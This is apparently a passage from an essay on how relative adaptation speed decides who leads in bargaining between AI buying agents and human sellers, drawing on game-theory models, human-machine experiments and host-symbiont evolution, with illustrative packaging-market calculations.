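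One defence is structural similarity, the idea that a model can explain a real group if it shares the features that matter. This defence is hard to rely on for the bargaining models, because small changes can reverse their predictions. In O'Connor's simulations, risk aversion or a few aggressive opening demands turned a Red Queen effect into a Red King effect. So a model that leaves out how cautious the sellers are could resemble the packaging market in most respects and still predict the wrong winner.

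The second defence is experimental confirmation. The experiment by Mohseni and colleagues is relevant, but its result is borderline and it doesn't isolate the effect of speed. It also lasted about half an hour, and the participants were strangers who didn't know they belonged to groups. Discrimination in academic life develops over decades, among people who usually do know.

The third is that the models offer a "how-possibly" explanation, which is one way a pattern could have arisen. This is an achievement if people had thought the pattern required prejudice. But prejudice, unequal power and historical accident can also produce unequal shares, so showing that speed could have produced them is weak evidence that it did.

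The best reply is to make a weaker claim. Mohseni and colleagues say that the effect can't by itself explain any particular case of inequality, and that one important use of such models is to point to processes worth testing. The effect also appears under many different learning rules, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

This reply is stronger for AI agents, because experimenters can set their adaptation speed directly, whereas nobody can rerun the history of a profession with slower learners. Until someone runs such experiments, figures such as the turning point at 3.33 are hypotheses about real markets.

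### When people stop adjusting

People can adapt within minutes when they get quick feedback from one partner, and they carry some of what they learn to the next. There is much less evidence that they keep adapting. In the bargaining experiment, some participants chose 4 at the start and never tried 6, even when 6 would have earned them more. Others kept choosing 6 even though it earned them less. Both groups got new evidence after every game, but their adaptation speed was zero.

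Ideas about fairness can have the same effect. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that some majority members didn't want to earn more than their opponents. Others may have been avoiding risk, with little to gain by taking it. Against a minority that demanded 4 in 69% of games, demanding 6 earned about 4.1 on average, compared with a certain 4. In a real market, a manager who thinks only an even split is fair might refuse 4 for years, whatever it costs.

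People may also leave the learning to others. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated people in a changing world who could either find out for themselves what worked, which carried a penalty, or ask an AI, which carried none. The AI knew only what the population had already learned. Adding it didn't raise the share of people who behaved correctly, which stayed at about 58%, because copying is useful only if somebody is still collecting new evidence. The simulation is very simple, but sales managers who all asked an AI assistant what to charge could be slow to notice that a buying agent had changed.

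Even a manager who learns quickly may lack the authority to act. Suppose the manager discovers that an agent now accepts 96, but the firm sets its prices once a year. On average, six months will pass before the discovery affects a demand. At the recent pace, the developer could release three or four new versions of the agent's model in that time.

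## Who adapts to whom when several timescales run at once

When one side changes much more slowly than the other, it stays the same long enough for the faster side to adjust to it. A packaging firm that reviews its prices once a year is slower than a buying agent that changes every week, but faster than an agent that stays the same for several years.

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied computer models that judge people. A bank might use credit scores to decide who gets a loan, and applicants might open several credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier research assumed that the bank sets its rule first and applicants immediately respond in the way that serves them best, which always makes the bank the leader and the applicants the followers. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn gradually and found that the side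 that updates less often becomes the leader.

### Leading by being slow

They divide time into epochs. The slower side changes its behaviour once, at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then makes a fixed number of updates, τ, before the next epoch. If τ is large, the faster side settles on its best reply within the epoch, so the slower side's reward depends on how well its choice does against that reply.

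A decision-maker is proactive if it updates less often than the people it judges, and reactive if it updates more often. Informally, the main theorem is that learning with a proactive decision-maker ends at the outcome the decision-maker would pick if it moved first and people then responded. With a reactive decision-maker, learning ends at the outcome people would pick if they moved first.

If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers revise their emails once a week, getting past the current filter helps them little, and they do better by writing emails that will still attract clicks after the filter has reacted.

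Zrnic and colleagues also cite research on ride-sharing drivers. The platforms' software raises fares when few drivers are available. Drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for fares to surge and then logged back on. They could lead the pricing software because it reacted quickly and predictably.

Both sides can prefer this order. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from a score, each real point of which is worth 1, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2 points. If random variation is left out, Zrnic and colleagues' formulas for linear regression give these results:

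| | Applicants inflate by | Weight the lender gives each point | Applicants gain | Lender's loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When applicants lead, they limit how much they inflate the score because the lender will trust it less if they inflate it more. The lender makes smaller errors, and the applicants gain more because the lender still gives the score some weight.

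This depends on treating the applicants as a single learner. If everyone else inflated by 1, any one applicant would gain more by inflating by 2, since a single person has almost no effect on the lender's rule. The drivers avoided this problem by coordinating. Several hundred competing packaging firms would find it much harder to coordinate, so they may not be able to lead a fast buying agent deliberately.

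### When there are two stable prices

The theorem needs several other assumptions. Each side must always have a single best reply, and each order of play must have a single best outcome for the leader. The faster side must have time to settle. The slower side must learn well enough that its average result approaches that of the best fixed choice. The leader's results must change continuously with its choice. When the decision-maker leads, the proof also requires its loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that small improvements end at the best choice.

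A demand game with two stable outcomes violates some of these conditions. When the possible demands are 4 and 6, a slow agent's average earnings fall as it raises the share of rounds in which it demands 6. Once that share passes one third, the sellers switch to demanding 4 and the agent's earnings jump. At exactly one third, the sellers have no single best reply.

An agent that starts by demanding 6 on 20% of orders and learns by small steps will therefore reduce that share to zero and settle for 4, even though it could have had 6. To discover this, it would have to demand 6 on more than a third of orders for long enough for the sellers to adjust.

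The slow side must also judge its choices by the payoff it gets after the fast side responds. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader's learning rule includes a term for how the follower will respond. Populations under the replicator dynamics respond only to current payoffs, so the slow side in those models loses from many starting points, even against an extremely fast opponent. A leader that accounted for the follower's response would demand High and win from every starting point, whether the demands were 4 and 6 or 2 and 8.

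Leading is also not always better. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. The fast retailers reacted quickly to slower retailers' price changes. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily one charged about 10% more for the same products and the weekly ones about 30% more. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow firm prices higher because it knows its rival will react, which lets every firm charge more. The fast firm, as the follower, undercuts the slow one and earns more. These firms compete for customers, whereas the agent and a seller need to agree, so the advantage of following may not carry over to the packaging market.

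### Slow hosts and fast partners

A slowly adapting side can benefit from leading without foresight if selection shapes its behaviour. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) models hosts and the symbionts living inside them, such as legumes and their nitrogen-supplying bacteria. Each side can help the other to any degree between 0 and 1. Each unit of help lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, where b is larger than c. This is a prisoner's dilemma because giving less always raises the giver's own payoff.

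A host that receives help s gives back h = H₀ + (H₁ − H₀)s. It gives H₀ to a symbiont that does nothing and H₁ to one that helps fully. A symbiont gains b(H₁ − H₀) and loses c for each extra unit of help it gives, so it does best to help fully whenever H₁ − H₀ is greater than c/b. The least generous rule with this effect gives nothing to an idle symbiont and just over c/b to a fully helpful one. Frean and Abraham call a host with this rule a miser.

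With a benefit of b = 10 and a cost of c = 1, a miserly host gives back just over a tenth of what it receives. It earns about 9.9, while the symbiont earns barely more than zero. In a simulation of 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each, the symbionts went through 25 generations for every replacement of a host. Misers took over among the hosts, and the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) similarly reports that extortionate strategies can emerge in whichever of two populations evolves more slowly.

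The host in this model has two timescales. Its rule changes only over generations, but the host uses that rule to respond to each symbiont immediately. When Frean and Abraham made hosts respond to the average symbiont instead of to each one, both sides soon stopped helping. A buying agent with frozen weights is similar, because its rule stays the same for months while its replies depend on what each seller has just done.

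Frean and Abraham expect less extreme results where partners are free to leave, though, and sellers can take their packaging elsewhere. *Production possibility frontiers in phototroph:heterotroph symbioses*, a biological review, also criticises their model for implying that very different symbioses behave identically.

Damore and Gore (2011), in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, connect this to the Red King and Red Queen. If each host interacts only with its own symbionts and they evolve much faster than it does, the result is the same as if the host had moved first. This helps the host when both sides can gain from the relationship, and hurts it when one side's gain is the other's loss. Having separate symbionts probably matters because a host whose symbionts respond in a way that benefits it more will outperform its neighbours. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model,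 every member of a species faces the same partners, so the benefit of any response an individual prompts is shared with the rest of its species. By the same reasoning, a company with its own suppliers has more to gain from an agent that holds its position than a company that shares its suppliers with the rest of its industry.

The packaging market has two stable outcomes, and so does the model by Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*. A partner can help or harm its host, and the host can become better at favouring helpful partners, which is costly. The relationship ends either with a selective host and a helpful partner or with a barely selective host and a harmful one. Changing the relative speed of the two species leaves these outcomes where they are but moves the boundary between their basins of attraction:

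- If the partner evolves 20 times as fast, the result depends mostly on how selective the host is at the start. An unselective host soon turns a helpful partner into a harmful one, while a selective host does the reverse.
- At equal speeds, even an unselective host can become selective in time to keep a helpful partner.
- If the host evolves 20 times as fast, a harmful partner hardly ever becomes helpful for good. As soon as it stops doing harm, the host stops being selective, and the partner turns harmful again.

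Fast adaptation hurts the host in the last case because the host drops a useful defence too early. A buying agent that stopped comparing suppliers whenever prices looked fair could have the same problem. The first case resembles a frozen agent facing sellers that adapt quickly, where the agent's initial settings matter most.

### Following within a conversation, leading between releases

An AI system can be the follower on one timescale and the leader on another. During a conversation, a buying agent adjusts to a seller who holds firm. Over the following weeks, the agent's way of adjusting stays the same, and sellers learn how to deal with it.

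Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden tested both roles on people in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023). Participants moved a mouse or finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action and on the hidden action of a machine, which was programmed to reduce a different quantity. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants.

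In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action during each trial. When it adjusted most slowly, play ended near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own action. When it adjusted fastest, the machine became a follower and people benefited, because play ended near the outcome that was best for them given the machine's reply.

In the third experiment, the machine followed a fixed rule for responding to people during each trial and changed the rule between trials. It tried two slightly different rules, compared its costs under each and moved towards the better one. After several rounds of this, its costs were close to the lowest possible, but the participants were worse off. They were still responding well to what they saw, which the machine was controlling through its choice of rule.

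Changing the rule between trials was not enough by itself to favour the machine. In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it and chose its best rule from that estimate, which shifted the result in people's favour. The third experiment's method worked better for the machine because it compared rules by their results after people had responded.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect of fast adjustment during a trial, with 30 online participants per version. When participants could also see what nearby actions would cost, play moved back towards the Nash equilibrium. The display calculated those costs from the machine's current action, so it may have encouraged people to ignore how the machine would reply. Both sets of experiments used smoothly varying actions instead of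 two competing conventions, so they support the distinction between the two roles more strongly than they support any forecast about prices.

Two AI systems can show the same pattern. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small models on the prisoner's dilemma against many fixed opponents. The models learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a 100-round game and switch to the best reply. The researchers then froze one model and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort the frozen model by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two models that had learned extortion trained against each other, they became more cooperative.

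Both the frozen model and Frean and Abraham's misers reacted quickly with a fixed rule, but the frozen model lost and the misers won. This is probably because the misers' rule evolved among partners that were adapting to it, while the frozen model had learned from opponents that never changed. A buying agent trained on old transcripts would be in the frozen model's position, since the sellers in those transcripts can't adapt to the agent. Testing several rules on real sellers for a few months each would be closer to how the misers' rule evolved.

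### Four tests for a timescale

These results suggest four questions to ask about any way an AI system changes. The questions are inferred from the models and experiments, and nobody seems to have tried them on a real market.

1. **Does the change last until the next encounter?** A convention rests on what each side expects next time. If the agent returns to its old behaviour after every conversation, sellers will learn to expect the old behaviour, including any habit of giving way.
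2. **Does it reach the other copies or members?** A change that affects one seller can create a convention with that seller. To shape a convention across the market, it has to spread to the agent's dealings with the others. The same applies when one sales manager learns something and the rest of the trade doesn't.
3. **Do the payoffs of the interaction drive it?** An agent that demands less because sellers keep refusing is adapting to them. An agent that demands less because its developer changed the safety training is not, although the sellers will still have to adjust.
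4. **Does it happen before the other side has settled?** If the sellers settle between two changes in the agent, they are adapting to a fixed opponent. The next change may overturn the convention, but it comes too late to influence how the convention formed.

A timescale that passes all four tests counts towards the AI side's adaptation speed for the whole market. A timescale that fails only the second test counts for individual pairs. If no timescale passes the first, third and fourth tests, the AI side's speed is effectively zero, and its existing rule determines what the sellers learn.

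### Sellers who revise every week

As an illustration, suppose 300 sellers each receive one order a week, the possible demands are 4 and 6, and half the sellers demand 6 at first. At the end of each week, a quarter of the sellers who would do better with the other demand switch to it. The agent initially sticks to a demand of 6 on 60% of orders. The table applies the four tests to the agent's possible changes.

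| Change in the agent | Lasts? | Reaches other copies? | Driven by payoffs? | Before sellers settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context adaptation | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Notes on each seller | Yes | No | If they record refusals and the agent uses them | Yes |
| Update every five hours | Yes | Yes | If the reward tracks profit | If the steps are large enough |
| New release after six months | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |

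**A model fixed for six months.** Sellers do better by demanding 4, since 60% is above the threshold of one third. The share demanding 6 falls from 50% to about 38% after one week and 5% after eight weeks. By then the sellers have settled, with four months left before the next release, and the agent earns 5.2 on average against sellers that demand 4.

**A model updated every five hours.** The model completes 33 updates between one weekly revision and the next. Suppose a provider trains it on similar deals from many companies, so that each update has enough data. The reward would also have to be the profit from each deal. The reward that Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer comes instead from users' reactions to code.

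Half the sellers demand 6 at first, so the agent does better by demanding 4. If each update raises the odds of demanding 4 by 10%, the agent demands 4 on 94% of orders by the end of the first week. The sellers then find that demanding 6 works and settle on it. The agent starts out behaving like the fixed model but ends up with the smaller share because it adjusts before the sellers do.

If each update changes the odds by only 1%, the agent still demands 6 on 52% of orders after one week and 44% after two weeks. By then, only 28% of sellers demand 6, so the agent does better by demanding 6 again, and the sellers settle on 4.

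With demands of 2 and 8, the threshold is three quarters, and the results change:

| Agent | Sellers settle on, with demands of 4 and 6 | Sellers settle on, with demands of 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for six months | 4 | 8 |
| Updated every five hours, in steps of 10% | 6 | 2 |
| Updated every five hours, in steps of 1% | 4 | 2 |

The fixed agent now does badly because demanding 8 on 60% of orders isn't enough to make sellers back down. Frequent updates help because they raise the agent's demands before the sellers' demands have risen far.

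In this case the model's weights are again fixed, but the agent keeps notes on each seller and reads the record of its earlier orders with them. The agent and the seller each get one new observation a week, so neither has time to finish adapting while the other stays the same. Who adapts to whom depends on how each responds to a failed order.

Suppose each side can demand 4 or 6, every pair starts with both demanding 6, and the agent gives way after three failed orders. The managers are equally likely to give way after one, two, three or four. The 150 managers who give way after one or two end up with 4, and the 75 who would wait for four get 6. In the remaining 75 pairs, both sides drop to 4 in the same week and have to sort out the unclaimed 2.

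Different sellers in the market then have different conventions with the agent, even though every conversation uses the same weights. If the company told the agent to wait for five failures, all 300 sellers would give way first, after a total of 750 failed orders. How much the agent remembers could also matter later. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves, for a different class of repeated games, that the length of players' recall can affect which equilibrium they reach in the long run, even if they otherwise learn in the same way. In the packaging market, the company can change the length of the agent's recall by editing a setting, and can turn 300 separate records into one by letting the agent's sessions share their notes.
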